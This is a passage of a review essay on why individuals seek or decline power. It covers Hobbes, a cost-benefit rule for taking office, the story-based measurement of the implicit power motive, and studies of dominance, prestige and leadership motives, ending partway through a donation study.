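# The desire for power in individuals, and why many people do not seek it

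## What wanting power means, and why refusing it is a puzzle

Power is the capacity to control important outcomes, whether one's own or other people's. Someone who wants power may want to be president, to have the last word at home, or to have a job where nobody checks their hours. Psychologists have studied this desire mainly as a trait that varies from person to person. Political scientists have studied the decision to run for office, and philosophers have asked whether every creature with aims must want some power.

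Imagine a nurse who has worked on the same hospital ward for fifteen years. She wants more staff on the night shift, fewer patients sent home too early, a higher salary and some say over her hours. The hospital offers her the post of head of nursing, which would help her get most of these things. She thinks about it over a weekend and turns it down.

Refusing power is harder to explain than refusing a free fishing licence, because a person may not fish but is likely to have some use for power. The psychologists Pratto, Lee and colleagues point out in *Power Basis Theory* that people's quality of life, from food, housing and medical care to safety and company, tracks how much stable power they have. Someone who refuses power therefore seems to refuse help with their own aims, including the unselfish ones. Cassar, Pate and Rigdon (2026) found that more generous people were less willing to run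 for election, so the people most inclined to help others often avoid the positions that would let them do it.

The nurse may doubt that the job carries any real control, dread the evening phone calls, or dislike giving orders to friends. Telling these reasons apart requires separate terms for them.

### Power and its neighbours

Scholars have never agreed on a definition of power. Pratto and colleagues list several in common use, including forcing others to do one's will, changing what others do, and personal freedom. They themselves define power as the means to meet survival needs or to create deficits in them. Sturm and Antonakis (2015) compared more than twenty definitions in *Interpersonal Power*, a review for management scholars, and settled on "having the discretion and the means to asymmetrically enforce one's will over others". Discretion is the freedom to act as one chooses, and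 the means can be money, expertise, charisma or the ability to punish.

Many researchers define power more narrowly, as control over valued resources. Sturm and Antonakis object that a man can have power over a woman without controlling any resource she needs, if she has promised to help him and cares too much about her word to break it. Defining power as the capacity to control outcomes covers this case, as well as control over matters that affect only the person who has it.

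Power in this sense includes *influence*, which is changing what others do or get, and *autonomy*, which is freedom from control by others. Sturm and Antonakis include both in interpersonal power, though they prefer to treat influence as an outcome of power, because a person can hold power without using it. That objection doesn't apply if influence means the capacity to change what others do, whether or not the person uses it.

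No employer or landlord can tell a rich recluse what to do, but he has little influence over anyone else. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes would have doubted that he had power at all. In the chapter of *Leviathan* (1651) titled *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour and Worthiness*, Hobbes counts riches as power when their owner is generous, because generosity wins friends and servants. Without generosity, he thought, riches only expose their owner to envy.

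*Status* is the respect a person receives from others, which may come with or without power. An admired scientist may fill lecture halls but be unable to get her dean to approve a laboratory budget. Hobbes called the sciences "small power" because only people who have learned a science can recognise it in someone else. Status and power may also be associated with different conduct. Sturm and Antonakis cite Blader and Chen (2012), who found that status was associated with treating others more justly and power with treating them less justly.

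A junior official with a veto over building permits is in the opposite position to the scientist. Few people know his name and fewer admire him, but developers need his approval to build. His power rests on *authority*, the recognised right to decide that comes with a position. A person can have authority but very little power, as when a constitutional monarch signs laws she could not in practice refuse.

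*Leadership* is guiding a group towards a goal. The official with the veto has power but leads nobody, and a colleague with no title may lead an office through a crisis. Leadership takes time and attracts blame, so a person can want power without wanting to lead.

The post of head of nursing combines these things. It carries authority over the rota, influence over the hospital and the job of leading several hundred people. It might raise the nurse's status with the managers and lower it with her old friends on the ward. It could easily reduce her autonomy, because a head of nursing, unlike a ward nurse, has to answer calls after her shift. Someone who "turns down power" may therefore be refusing only one of these things, or protecting another that they already have.

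### Means, end and by-product

Pratto and colleagues describe two explanations from earlier research for why people want power. One is that power-hungry people have peculiar motivations, and the other is that power enables people to get what they want. Their own theory is closer to the second. They argue that ordinary needs such as food, safety and belonging are enough to make power matter to everyone.

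A nurse who takes a promotion to fix the night shift wants power as a means. If the hospital fixed the night shift tomorrow, that reason for taking the job would be gone. A colleague who enjoys being the one who decides would still want the job, because he has a *direct taste for power*, meaning that he likes exercising power apart from what it brings. The taste can also be negative, as in people who dislike overruling others even when they are sure they are right, and who would give something up to avoid it.

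Power also comes to people who were aiming at something else, so a person's job title doesn't show that they wanted power. A surgeon who cares only about a difficult operation may become the one person who can teach it, and end up running the department because every decision about the operation already goes through her.

Running for office does not always show a desire for power. Black (1972), in *A Theory of Political Ambition*, notes that some local lawyers ran for the publicity, hoping to attract clients at a time when state law normally forbade them to advertise. Black adds that it makes sense for such a candidate to spend as little as possible on the campaign.

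### Hobbes on the restless desire for power

The best-known argument that everyone wants power treats it purely as a means. Hobbes defines a person's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". Anyone who wants to obtain something in the future therefore has some reason to want power now.

Hobbes completes the argument in the next chapter of *Leviathan*, *Of the Difference of Manners*. He first denies that desire comes to rest in any final good. He says happiness is a continual movement from one object of desire to the next, and a man whose desires had ended could no more live than one whose senses had stopped. People therefore want to enjoy things more than once, and to be sure of getting whatever they will desire later. But they cannot hold on to the power and means to live well without acquiring more. Hobbes concludes that all mankind has "a perpetual and restless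 desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death".

Hobbes says that people who seek more power are not always greedy. A man might be content with moderate power if he could count on keeping it. Hobbes's example is kings, who already have the greatest power and still work to secure it through laws at home and wars abroad. Competition makes the problem worse because one competitor gets what he wants by killing, subduing, supplanting or repelling the other.

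The argument depends on its claim about insecurity. If rivals can take anything that a person cannot defend, it is dangerous not to seek more power, and the conclusion is persuasive. But when courts, contracts and pensions protect moderate holdings, a person can often keep what she has without gaining power over anyone, as the nurse can keep her salary and her ward.

In the chapter that contains the classic statement of a universal desire for power, Hobbes also allows for people who are happy to let others rule. He writes that the desire for ease disposes people to obey a common power, and that the desire for knowledge does too, because it contains a desire for leisure and therefore for someone else's protection. He finds ambition in particular kinds of people, such as those who think highly of their own wisdom in government and are not honoured for it unless they hold office. His argument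 rests on reasoning and political observation, and he does not measure how common either type is.

### A rule for keeping the reasons apart

A short sum helps to separate the reasons for which someone might seek or refuse a position. A person seeks it if

p × B + D − C > 0

where *p* is the chance of success, *B* is what the power would bring, *D* is the direct taste for power, which may be negative, and *C* is the cost of getting and holding the position.

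The sum comes from political scientists' attempts to explain voting. Sanders (1980), in *On the Costs, Utilities and Simple Joys of Voting*, traces its first form to the economist Anthony Downs, who in 1957 defined the reward of voting as PB − C. B is the difference a voter sees between the parties, P is the chance that one vote brings the preferred party victory, and C is the cost of voting. In a presidential election P is so small that almost any cost outweighs PB, so voting looks irrational for nearly everybody. Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, found it bizarre that a theory meant to explain political behaviour implied that the most basic political act was irrational. They added a term D for the satisfaction of doing one's duty as a citizen. They did not multiply D by P because a voter gets that satisfaction whichever party wins.

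Black applied the same kind of reasoning to politicians' careers, using interviews with 435 city councillors in 89 cities in the San Francisco Bay region. He assumed that they chose between quitting, seeking re-election and trying for higher office by weighing their chances, the value of each option and the investment it required. That investment included more than money, since candidates and their families also have to bear the hostility of a bitter campaign.

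The rule above replaces civic duty in Riker and Ordeshook's model with a taste for power. Voters get the satisfaction of doing their duty from voting itself, but candidates enjoy commanding people only if they win, so D must be the taste for power discounted for the chance of losing. The costs of holding the position must be discounted in the same way, but not the costs of seeking it, which candidates bear even if they lose.

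Suppose the nurse could score everything in the same imaginary points. What the power would bring is worth 10 to her. She sees one chance in five that the board will keep the budget to itself and leave her with a title and no control, so p is 0.8. She dislikes giving orders, which makes D −3, and the lost evenings and extra worry come to 6. The sum is 8 − 3 − 6 = −1, and she declines. Small changes in her situation or temperament give different results:

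| Case | p | B | D | C | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse as described | 0.8 | 10 | −3 | 6 | −1 | declines |
| She enjoys being in charge | 0.8 | 10 | +1 | 6 | +3 | accepts |
| A deputy takes over the evening calls | 0.8 | 10 | −3 | 4 | +1 | accepts |
| Twice as much is at stake | 0.8 | 20 | −3 | 6 | +7 | accepts |
| She enjoys being in charge but doubts the board | 0.4 | 10 | +1 | 6 | −1 | declines |

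The nurse who dislikes power and the nurse who enjoys it but distrusts the board find the job equally unappealing overall, and both decline it. Their refusals look identical to an observer. A higher salary or a lighter workload might persuade the first nurse to accept, even though she would still dislike giving orders.

The rule is a way to organize the factors in a decision, not a finding about how people think. Sanders says that voters do not work through such an equation before going to the polls, and she doubts that its parts share a common unit. Black also had trouble finding a common unit when he tried to add up the costs of a campaign. He warned, too, that chance and cost are not independent, since candidates who spend more are generally more likely to win.

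People also may not give their chances as much weight as the formula does. Sanders compared turnout between groups among 1,734 Americans surveyed about the 1972 election. Turnout was higher among those who cared more about the result in 34 of 36 comparisons. A stronger sense of duty and lower costs each went with higher turnout in 83 percent of comparisons. Expecting a close race, her stand-in for P, went with higher turnout in only 11 of 18, and the average difference was under two percentage points. Her results only suggest that people underweight their chances, because her measures were rough (she measured duty with a single survey statement) and voting is a much smaller decision than taking a job.

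Instrumental convergence, which philosophers discuss mainly in connection with advanced AI, is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, including power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that many of the other means usually proposed, such as resources, information and staying alive, are themselves ways of having power to achieve one's goals. In the sum above, instrumental convergence implies that p × B is positive for nearly everyone, but leaves open whether it outweighs a dislike of power or a high cost. Personality research mostly concerns D, or how people who would gain much the same from a position differ in their feelings about exercising power.

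D is also the easiest term to abuse. An observer can explain any refusal afterwards by assigning the person a low enough taste for power, and any bid for office by assigning a high enough one. Riker and Ordeshook faced this problem with civic duty. They conceded that if rationality means only choosing what one prefers, almost all behaviour is rational and the assumption is close to a tautology. They accepted this, whereas Downs had defined rationality more narrowly to avoid it. A taste for power explains a decision only if researchers can measure the taste separately from the decision.

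Such measurements usually yield a correlation, a number between −1 and +1 that expresses how closely two measures rise and fall together. A correlation is negative when one measure tends to fall as the other rises, as Cassar and colleagues found with generosity and willingness to run. That correlation does not by itself establish that generosity puts anyone off running. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies of the same question into one overall estimate. Preregistration means that researchers record their predictions and planned analyses before they see the data, so that they cannot later present a chance pattern as one they had predicted.

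## The need for power as a motive read from imaginative stories

The *power motive*, or need for power, is a lasting disposition to find it rewarding to have an impact on others. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people how much they enjoy being in charge. But someone applying for a management job may exaggerate, someone who finds ambition unattractive may deny having any, and both may be mistaken about themselves.

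In the 1950s the American psychologist David McClelland and his colleagues looked for a way around this problem. They doubted that people can observe their own motives, so they asked people to write stories about pictures and searched the stories for motives. A motive that researchers infer from what people write or do is an *implicit motive*, and one that people report when asked is an *explicit motive*.

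### From aroused stories to a scoring manual

McClelland and his colleagues began with the achievement motive. They put some people in situations where success and failure mattered, left others in a neutral situation, and had everyone write stories about the same pictures. They based their scoring rules on the themes that appeared more often in the first group's stories.

The psychologist David Winter applied this method to power in 1973. He compared how charismatic speeches and neutral travel reports affected the stories people wrote (Schultheiss and Köllner, 2021, *Implicit motives*). Winter was revising a scoring system that Joseph Veroff had published in 1957. Veroff had defined the motive as a concern with controlling the means of influence, but his high scorers behaved assertively in only some studies. Schultheiss and Pang (2007), in *Measuring implicit motives*, explain that researchers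 came to read a high score on Veroff's system as fear of weakness, with people wanting control mainly so that nobody else could use it against them. Winter therefore broadened the definition to a concern with having an impact on other people or the world.

Winter later combined shortened versions of the scoring systems for power, achievement and affiliation (the wish for close, friendly relationships) in a single manual, which most researchers now use. He tested the combined rules on stories from the original experiments, and they still distinguished writers whose motives had been aroused from neutral ones.

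Schultheiss and Köllner regard these experiments as strong evidence that the measure is valid, because changing the motive changes the score. However, the experiments aroused the motive only temporarily. Someone who writes about power may have a strong lasting motive, or may have just had an argument. Researchers need other evidence to tell these apart, such as whether the same person writes about power again a few weeks later.

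### Taking the test

The *Picture Story Exercise* is a test in which people write stories about pictures and coders count the motive themes in the stories. According to Schultheiss and Pang, the researcher first chooses four to eight pictures of people in everyday situations, such as two women in a laboratory or a ship's captain talking to a passenger. With a single picture, fewer than 40 percent of people write anything that coders can score for any motive. Researchers usually need at least five pictures to get a good spread of scores.

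A good picture is ambiguous. Nearly everyone who sees a picture of one boxer punching another in the face writes about the fight, so the stories reveal little about the writers. When the picture shows a boxer staring into space, one person may write about a knockout and another about the boxer's plans to spend the evening with his sweetheart.

Participants see each picture for 10 to 15 seconds. The researcher then removes it, so that they don't simply describe it, and gives them about five minutes to write a story. They also get a few guiding questions about who the people in the picture are, what happened before, what those people want and what will happen next. Researchers avoid calling the exercise a test, keep any stopwatch out of sight and schedule it at the start of the session, because pressure and earlier tasks can change what people write.

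### Scoring a story

Coders read the stories without knowing who wrote them. Winter's manual recognises six kinds of power imagery:

- strong, forceful action that affects others
- controlling or regulating other people
- trying to influence, persuade or convince
- giving help, advice or support that nobody requested
- trying to impress others, or caring about fame and prestige
- causing strong emotions in other people

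The list is broader than the everyday idea of a power-hungry person. A character who offers unwanted advice scores for power, as does one who threatens someone. A character's rank does not count by itself. The list covers only influence over others, so a character who quits her job to escape her boss's control would not score for that.

Suppose someone writes this story about the ship's captain:

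*A ferry captain with thirty years at sea is standing on deck. A passenger is trying to talk him into sailing before the storm has passed. The passenger misses his daughter and longs to be home with her. The captain orders him back to his cabin. He wants to make the crossing without a single mistake. When he describes the storm at dinner the next day, the whole table gasps.*

| Part of the story | Score |
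|---|---|
| The captain has thirty years at sea | none |
| The passenger tries to talk him into sailing | power (persuasion) |
| The passenger misses his daughter | affiliation (sadness about separation) |
| The captain orders him back to his cabin | power (control) |
| He wants to make no mistakes | achievement (high standard of performance) |
| The whole table gasps | power (strong emotion in others) |

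The story contains three power images in 70 words, which is unusually many. In *Are Implicit and Explicit Motive Measures Statistically Independent?* (2009), Schultheiss, Yankova and colleagues studied 190 students, who averaged about five power images each across eight stories totaling about 940 words.

People who write more also tend to produce more power images, so researchers have to correct for length. They can calculate the number of images per thousand words, so that 6 power images score 10 in a 600-word story set but 6 in a 1,000-word set. They can also predict each person's score from the number of words they wrote and use the difference between the actual and predicted scores. Schultheiss and Pang recommend this method when the score per thousand words still rises or falls noticeably with length.

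Coders must also show that they apply the rules in the same way as an expert. To measure agreement, researchers double the number of images that both coders found and divide by the sum of the two coders' totals. If an expert finds all three power images in the ferry story and a trainee finds only two of them, their agreement is (2 × 2) / (3 + 2), or 80 percent. Trainees need at least 85 percent agreement on practice stories before scoring real ones, and Schultheiss and Pang recommend at least twelve hours of practice.

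### Coding by computer

An experienced coder takes two to five minutes per story. Schultheiss and Pang estimate that a study with 80 participants and six pictures needs 16 to 40 hours of coding. Researchers have tried for decades to automate this work.

Early programs counted words from a list, such as "influence" and "struggle". Schultheiss (2013), in *Are implicit motives revealed in mere words?*, reports that power scores from one of these lists correlated with expert coders' scores at between .41 and .73, and that the list's creator concluded it did not work well for that motive. Schultheiss illustrates the difficulty with a sentence about a captain who is famous for saving his crew from certain death. A coder scores it for power by recognising the image from the sentence as a whole, but hardly any of its words apart from "famous" have much to do with power.

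Language models can take the whole sentence into account. In *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'*, Nilsson and colleagues (2025) trained models to code power, achievement and affiliation. The *Supplemental Material for Automatic Implicit Motives Codings* gives the power model's agreement as .92, where 1 is perfect. In four earlier studies, agreement between human coders averaged .75 for power. The comparison is loose because those coders scored different stories. Human agreement was higher, between .83 and .89, in studies that averaged several coders' scores.

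Other researchers have had similar success. *Automatically Coding Implicit Motives in Picture Story Exercises* introduces a program that its developers describe as about as accurate as expert coders, even on translated stories. *Motivational Computing* (2026), a post about a third model, reports that it does less well with idioms, metaphors and motives that the writer only hints at. General-purpose chatbots may be less accurate than models trained for the task. In *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026), ratings of picture stories by the best of them correlated with expert ratings at .60 to .68, though the scoring system does not measure the power motive.

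The three specialised models described in *Comparing automated Implicit Motive models* (2026) were all trained on picture stories, but researchers have begun to use them on other kinds of text. For example, *Who We Are, Where We Are* (2026), a study of mental health, applied Nilsson and colleagues' models to participants' language, sentence by sentence. High agreement on picture stories does not guarantee that a model works equally well on a diary or a social media post.

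Computers make it practical to score stories from thousands of people instead of dozens. But they can only remove errors that come from scoring, and most of the inconsistency in power scores comes from the people who write the stories.

### Whether people write the same way twice

In *The reliability of a Picture Story Exercise measure of implicit motives*, Schultheiss, Liening and Schad (2008) tested 90 students at the University of Michigan twice, two weeks apart. In each session the students wrote stories about the same eight pictures in random order, and two coders scored every story. The coders' power scores correlated at .86 for the first session and .78 for the second.

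The students were much less consistent from one picture to the next. Psychologists usually measure this consistency with *Cronbach's alpha*, which is close to 1 when people who score high on one part of a test also score high on the others. Alpha for power was .38 in the first session and .43 in the second. A standard dominance questionnaire had an alpha of .81 in the 2009 study of 190 students.

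The students' total power scores in the two sessions correlated at .39. On average, a student who scored well above the mean in the first session kept only about two-fifths of that lead in the second. This was lower than earlier research had suggested. Schultheiss and Pang had combined the results of many such studies and found that the expected correlation between two sessions follows a simple formula:

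expected correlation = 0.71 − 0.13 × log₁₀(days between sessions)

The formula gives .60 after a week, about .56 after two weeks and .37 after a year. Schultheiss, Liening and Schad suspect that their power result was low because their pictures prompted more stories about friendship than about power.

Critics have focused on the low consistency between people's scores on different pictures. The sociologist Doris Entwisle argued in 1972 that a test whose parts agree so poorly is unlikely to predict anything. The psychologist John Atkinson, who had worked with McClelland, replied that motives come and go like hunger, so someone who has just written a story about power may have satisfied the need for a while and will write about something else next.

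Reuman's 1982 study of 61 male students supported Atkinson. The achievement motive correlated at .62 with the number of arithmetic problems attempted among students whose achievement scores varied a lot between pictures, but at only .20 among students with steadier scores. But each group was small. Tuerlinckx and colleagues also analysed stories from a very large sample in 2002 and found no sign that expressing a motive in one story made it less likely in the next.

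Schultheiss, Liening and Schad propose instead that each person associates power with particular situations. In both sessions of their study, one student wrote about power in response to the captain and a café scene but hardly at all in response to the boxer. Someone like this is inconsistent across pictures but consistent over time. Busch and Hofer found the same kind of stability over 18 months. In the first study, however, the average correlation for power between a student's patterns in the two sessions was only .21, so most of the variation from picture to picture remains unexplained.

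Low consistency between pictures is not a decisive objection, because a man who orders his family about may be meek at work, and a test that covers both settings should give mixed results for him. The correlation of .39 between sessions is a more serious problem. Researchers can still use such scores to compare large groups, where random errors tend to cancel out, but one sitting cannot reliably show how strong a particular person's power motive is.

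### When stories and self-reports disagree

Power scores from people's stories are almost unrelated to how they describe themselves. In the 2009 study, the correlation between these scores and scores on the dominance questionnaire was .02. One possible reason is that the two tests differ in too many ways. For example, the questionnaire has items about wanting to be a judge but none about giving unwanted help.

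Schultheiss, Yankova and colleagues therefore wrote a questionnaire to match the stories as closely as possible. Students looked at the same eight pictures again, imagined being one of the people in them, and said whether they would try to control, impress or persuade the others. Even then, their answers correlated only .18 with the power scores from their stories. This may have been chance, because a test of all three motives together found no reliable link between stories and answers. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Köllner and Schultheiss found an average correlation of .04 between implicit and explicit power motives, which is not reliably different from zero.

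McClelland and his followers concluded that people have two separate kinds of motive. On their account, implicit motives grow out of early emotional experiences that people never put into words, and explicit motives come from what people have learned to think and say about themselves. A sceptic might reply that the story test is too unreliable to correlate with anything.

Unreliability limits the correlation between two tests to roughly the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of .39 for the stories and .81 for the questionnaire, the limit is √(0.39 × 0.81), or about .56. If both tests measured the same motive, their correlation should be around .5. It is actually close to zero, so the two tests almost certainly measure different things.

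The best evidence that the stories measure a motive, and not something else such as a liking for dramatic plots, comes from studies of behaviour. Schultheiss and Brunstein found in 2002 that people with high power scores gestured more expressively and spoke more fluently when they tried to persuade someone, although the content of their arguments was no different. A liking for dramatic plots would not obviously have this effect.

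Studies of the achievement motive suggest that stories and self-reports also predict different kinds of behaviour. In Biernat's 1989 research, achievement scores from stories predicted how well people did at arithmetic, and self-reported achievement motivation predicted whether they volunteered to lead a group. Neither measure predicted the other outcome. If the same is true of power, a nurse's stories may show how much she would enjoy running a hospital, but how she describes herself may be a better guide to whether she applies for the job.

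Schultheiss and Köllner warn that this division is too simple to hold in every case. It can also protect the theory from criticism, because if story scores fail to predict a decision, a defender can always say that decisions are driven by explicit motives. Researchers can avoid this only by specifying beforehand which behaviour each measure should predict.

### Hope of power, fear of power and restraint

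Researchers have long tried to separate *hope of power*, an attraction to having an impact, from *fear of power*, a term they have used in two senses. People who score high on Veroff's system seem to fear the power of others. Winter also considered people who fear having power themselves, because of what it might do to their relations with others.

Schultheiss and Köllner doubt that researchers can measure a wish to gain power separately from a wish to escape other people's power. Experiments have mostly failed to arouse one wish without the other, and scores for the two tend to overlap and predict the same outcomes. They do think people range from liking to disliking the experience of having power. In their view, a very low score on the story test indicates dislike, and a middling score indicates indifference.

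The main example is a 2005 experiment in which people competed against an opponent. Those with high power scores were better at learning behaviour that helped them win and worse at learning behaviour that went with losing. People with low scores showed the reverse pattern, as if they had found winning unpleasant. Low scorers may therefore dislike power, like the nurse who dislikes giving orders. But being head of nursing has little in common with winning a laboratory contest, and participants can also score low because they were bored and wrote dull stories.

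The effects of a strong power motive may depend on *activity inhibition*, a tendency to restrain one's impulses. Researchers measure it by counting how often people use "not" and other negations. According to Schultheiss and Köllner, people with strong power motives and high inhibition tend to pursue influence in ways that suit the situation, while those with low inhibition pursue it in a more self-centred way.

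### Managers, leaders and presidents

McClelland combined these ideas in the *leadership motive pattern*: a strong need for power, a weak need for affiliation and high activity inhibition. In theory, managers with this pattern enjoy influencing people, are willing to make unpopular decisions and use their influence for the organisation's benefit. In a 1982 study, McClelland and Boyatzis found that managers with the pattern had risen significantly higher than the others after both 8 and 16 years.

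Steinmann, Ötting and Maier (2016), in *Need for Affiliation as a Motivational Add-On for Leadership Behaviors*, point out several weaknesses in this research. McClelland and Boyatzis used cut-off scores to sort managers into those with the pattern and those without it, which makes it hard to tell how much the power motive contributed by itself. The few studies that examined power and inhibition together found either no benefit for leaders' performance or a benefit only in certain organisations. Many studies report that the need for power alone helps leaders, but others report no effect or a negative one. The need for achievement seems to matter more in lower and technical management, where promotion depends on a person's own work.

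Steinmann and colleagues also doubted that a weak need for affiliation is still an advantage, now that managers do more coaching and teamwork. They gave the Picture Story Exercise to 70 leaders and asked one of each leader's subordinates about the leader's behaviour and their own satisfaction. The leaders' power scores alone had no significant association with any of the outcomes, but some combinations of motives did. Among leaders with a strong need for achievement, a stronger need for power was associated with more satisfied subordinates if the leader's need for affiliation was also strong, and with less satisfied subordinates if it was weak.

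Adding this three-way combination to the statistical model explained another 10.2 percent of the differences in subordinates' job satisfaction, 9.7 percent in their satisfaction with the leader, and 6.9 percent in how inspiring and supportive they found the leader's style. It did not help predict how well subordinates said they did their jobs. The combination also predicted leaders' career success, measured only by how their income had changed over the past twelve months.

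These percentages are large for personality research, but they come from only 70 pairs, and in a sample that small a few unusual leaders can produce or hide a three-way effect. The researchers also asked leaders to invite the subordinate they worked with most closely, who may have been more favourable than the rest of the team. Contrary to McClelland's theory, subordinates of leaders with higher activity inhibition were less satisfied with their jobs, with a correlation of −.32.

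Researchers can also apply Winter's manual to speeches, which lets them study leaders who have not written stories for them. Schultheiss and Köllner summarise his finding that US presidents with high power scores were more likely to start armed conflicts, more likely to be assassinated, and more highly regarded by historians. Winter found a similar link with armed conflict among South African leaders under apartheid. He also found that power imagery rose and affiliation imagery fell in the exchanges before international crises turned violent.

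There are too few presidents to rule out many other explanations, and presidents usually have help with their speeches. A president who expects a war may talk about force because of the situation rather than his personality. Historians may also rate wartime presidents more highly because those presidents had more to do.

Studies of managers and presidents include only people who already hold power. They can suggest how someone with a strong power motive will behave in office, but they cannot show whether people with a weak one turn such positions down.

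## Dominance, prestige and leadership as different things to want

Under Winter's manual, someone who writes about threats and someone who writes about applause can get the same power score, although they may want different things. Researchers have tried to separate these desires by first asking how people gain influence over others.

### Two routes to rank

People can gain rank through *dominance*, by using force, threats or intimidation, or through *prestige*, when others freely respect their skill or knowledge. Hospital staff may obey a surgeon because he shouts at anyone who doesn't, and follow an older nurse because she can find a vein in any patient. Henrich and Gil-White set out an evolutionary theory of the two routes in 2001. In *Two Ways to the Top* (2013), Cheng, Tracy and colleagues reported what they describe as the first direct test of that theory.

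The theory traces dominance to fights over food and mates, which are common among animals. Fighting harms both sides, so a weaker animal often does better by giving way. People also submit to protect something they value more than what they give up, but the threat is more often to a job or reputation than to physical safety.

According to the theory, prestige is probably unique to humans because it depends on learning from others. Copying a skilled hunter is easier than learning to hunt by trial and error. Learners gain most by copying the best hunter, so they compete for his company and defer to him in return for the chance to watch him. He gains influence because learners come to share his opinions, and because they go along with his wishes even when they disagree, to stay in his favour.

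This explains why the skills that bring prestige vary between groups. A brilliant professor has little influence over an amateur football team, whose members would rather learn from its best striker. It also explains why people seek out those they admire but avoid those they fear.

The same person can have both dominance and prestige. A teacher may dominate some pupils because she controls their marks, and have prestige with others who want to learn from her. But people differ in which one they usually rely on. Earlier studies linked dominance to aggression, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cynical view of people combined with a readiness to manipulate them), and prestige to agreeableness and lower testosterone levels.

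Many researchers had held that only one of the two routes works. Some argued that adults grant influence only to people who seem competent and generous, so dominance should bring no influence once prestige is taken into account. They cited experiments by Ridgeway in which an actor behaved domineeringly and gained no influence. Cheng and colleagues object that the actor posed no real threat, and that some participants saw him only on video. Other researchers argued that rank rests mainly on threats and toughness, which would mean that prestige brings no influence of its own.

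### A test with strangers

Cheng and colleagues divided 191 Canadian students into 36 same-sex groups of four to six strangers. The students imagined that they had crash-landed on the Moon, and each privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be for survival. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on a joint ranking, and each member would earn an extra five dollars if the ranking scored well.

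Afterwards the students rated each other on a seven-point scale for dominance ("I am afraid of him/her"), prestige ("I respect and admire him/her"), likability and influence. Two research assistants who did not know the hypotheses watched videos of the discussions and made their own ratings.

The researchers also measured influence without asking anyone's opinion, by comparing each student's private ranking with the group's final one:

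influence = − (sum over the 15 items of |private rank − group rank|)

A student who put the oxygen tanks first loses two points if the group put them third. A score of 0 means the group's ranking matched the student's exactly. The average score was −38, a difference of about two and a half places per item.

Dominance and prestige were unrelated, with a correlation of .01, and both went with more influence on every measure:

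| Measure | Correlation with dominance | Correlation with prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, rated by group members | .68 | .57 |
| Influence, rated by outside observers | .57 | .38 |
| Influence on the group's ranking | .17 | .17 |
| Likability, rated by group members | −.06 | .73 |
| Likability, rated by outside observers | −.18 | .38 |

These results held when the researchers allowed for differences between groups and included dominance and prestige in the same analysis, and they did not differ between men and women. More dominant members seemed more influential in 35 of the 36 groups, and more prestigious members did in 31. Dominant students had influence without being liked, so being liked does not explain the pattern.

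The correlations in the first row are probably too high, because the same people rated both things and may have assumed that a forceful person must be influential. Together, dominance and prestige accounted for 84 percent of the differences in influence as rated by group members, but only 12 percent of the differences in influence on the ranking. The ranking measure is also imperfect, because a student whose private ranking happened to be conventional would score well without persuading anyone.

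Dominance ratings were low, averaging 2.3 out of 7, so a "dominant" student was often someone the others found only slightly intimidating. The study also cannot show whether seeming impressive or frightening gave students influence or resulted from it, because a student who had just won an argument may have seemed more so afterwards.

In a second study, 59 other students watched clips of the discussions while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each saw six 20-second clips of the same three people, and then rated them. After the researchers adjusted for how much each person spoke and who sat in the middle, each extra point of dominance went with 1.6 more seconds of attention over the two minutes, and each extra point of prestige with 1.9 more. The person in the middle got about six more seconds of attention than the others.

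The viewers' ratings agreed well with those of the original group members (correlations of .79 for dominance and .66 for prestige), so people can judge both quickly. But the clips showed only 12 people. The viewers also gave their ratings after watching, so they may have formed stronger impressions of the people they happened to look at longest.

### Wanting to be feared, admired or responsible

People can gain influence by either route without having wanted it. Suessenbach, Loughnan and colleagues (2019), in *The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives*, therefore measured the desires themselves. They distinguish three:

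- the *dominance motive*, a desire to coerce others into doing what one wants
- the *prestige motive*, a desire for admiration and respect
- the *leadership motive*, a desire to take responsibility in a group and direct it towards a common goal

Some researchers treat leadership as a source of power separate from dominance, where a person takes power, and prestige, where others give it out of admiration. Members grant a leader power because the group needs direction, and usually somebody also has to claim it.

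The researchers selected ten items for each motive from an initial 57 questionnaire items, and also made shorter versions. They mainly used the one with six items per motive. Unlike the Picture Story Exercise, these scales measure explicit motives, so they depend on people's willingness to admit that they enjoy forcing others to obey.

People who want one of these kinds of power are more likely to want the others. Among 400 participants, the correlations between the three motives ranged from .39 to .53. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying traits that could explain why certain answers go together. A model with a single desire for power fitted the answers poorly. A model with three separate desires fitted well, and adding a general desire for power common to all the items improved the fit. In that last model, the general desire accounted for 47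 percent of the explained variation and the three specific desires for 53 percent.

Older questionnaires mostly measure one of the three motives. A widely used scale from the Personality Research Form is called a dominance scale, but it correlated at .89 with the leadership motive. Studies that link "dominance" to success at work may therefore have found that people who want to lead tend to do so, not that wanting to coerce people helps them succeed.

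The three motives also go with different temperaments and conduct, as these correlations from the sample of 400 show:

| Self-reported trait or behaviour | Dominance motive | Prestige motive | Leadership motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | .35 | no reliable link | .01 |
| Fear of losing one's reputation | .19 | about .55 | .22 |
| Helping others | .04 | .19 | .32 |
| Leading positions in the past five years | .19 | .23 | .42 |

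A person who wants to be admired depends on other people's opinions, and so has more reason to worry about reputation than someone who would rather be obeyed. When Suessenbach and colleagues statistically separated the effects of the dominance, prestige and leadership motives, only the prestige motive still predicted fear of losing one's reputation.

Similar but weaker differences appeared when money was involved. In one study, 250 people divided £3 between themselves and a stranger. They then twice received nothing from other supposed players, and divided £3 again. People with a stronger dominance motive gave less in the final round, with a correlation of −.17. The motive's effect did not differ reliably between the first and last rounds, so these people may have been less generous throughout rather than retaliating.

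In the donation study, 550 full-time workers in Britain earned £1.20 for taking part and could give any share of it to a charity. Before deciding, they saw a list of the supposed top 15 donors, on which their own names could appear. The researchers expected people with a strong prestige motive to give more, because public generosity attracts admiration.

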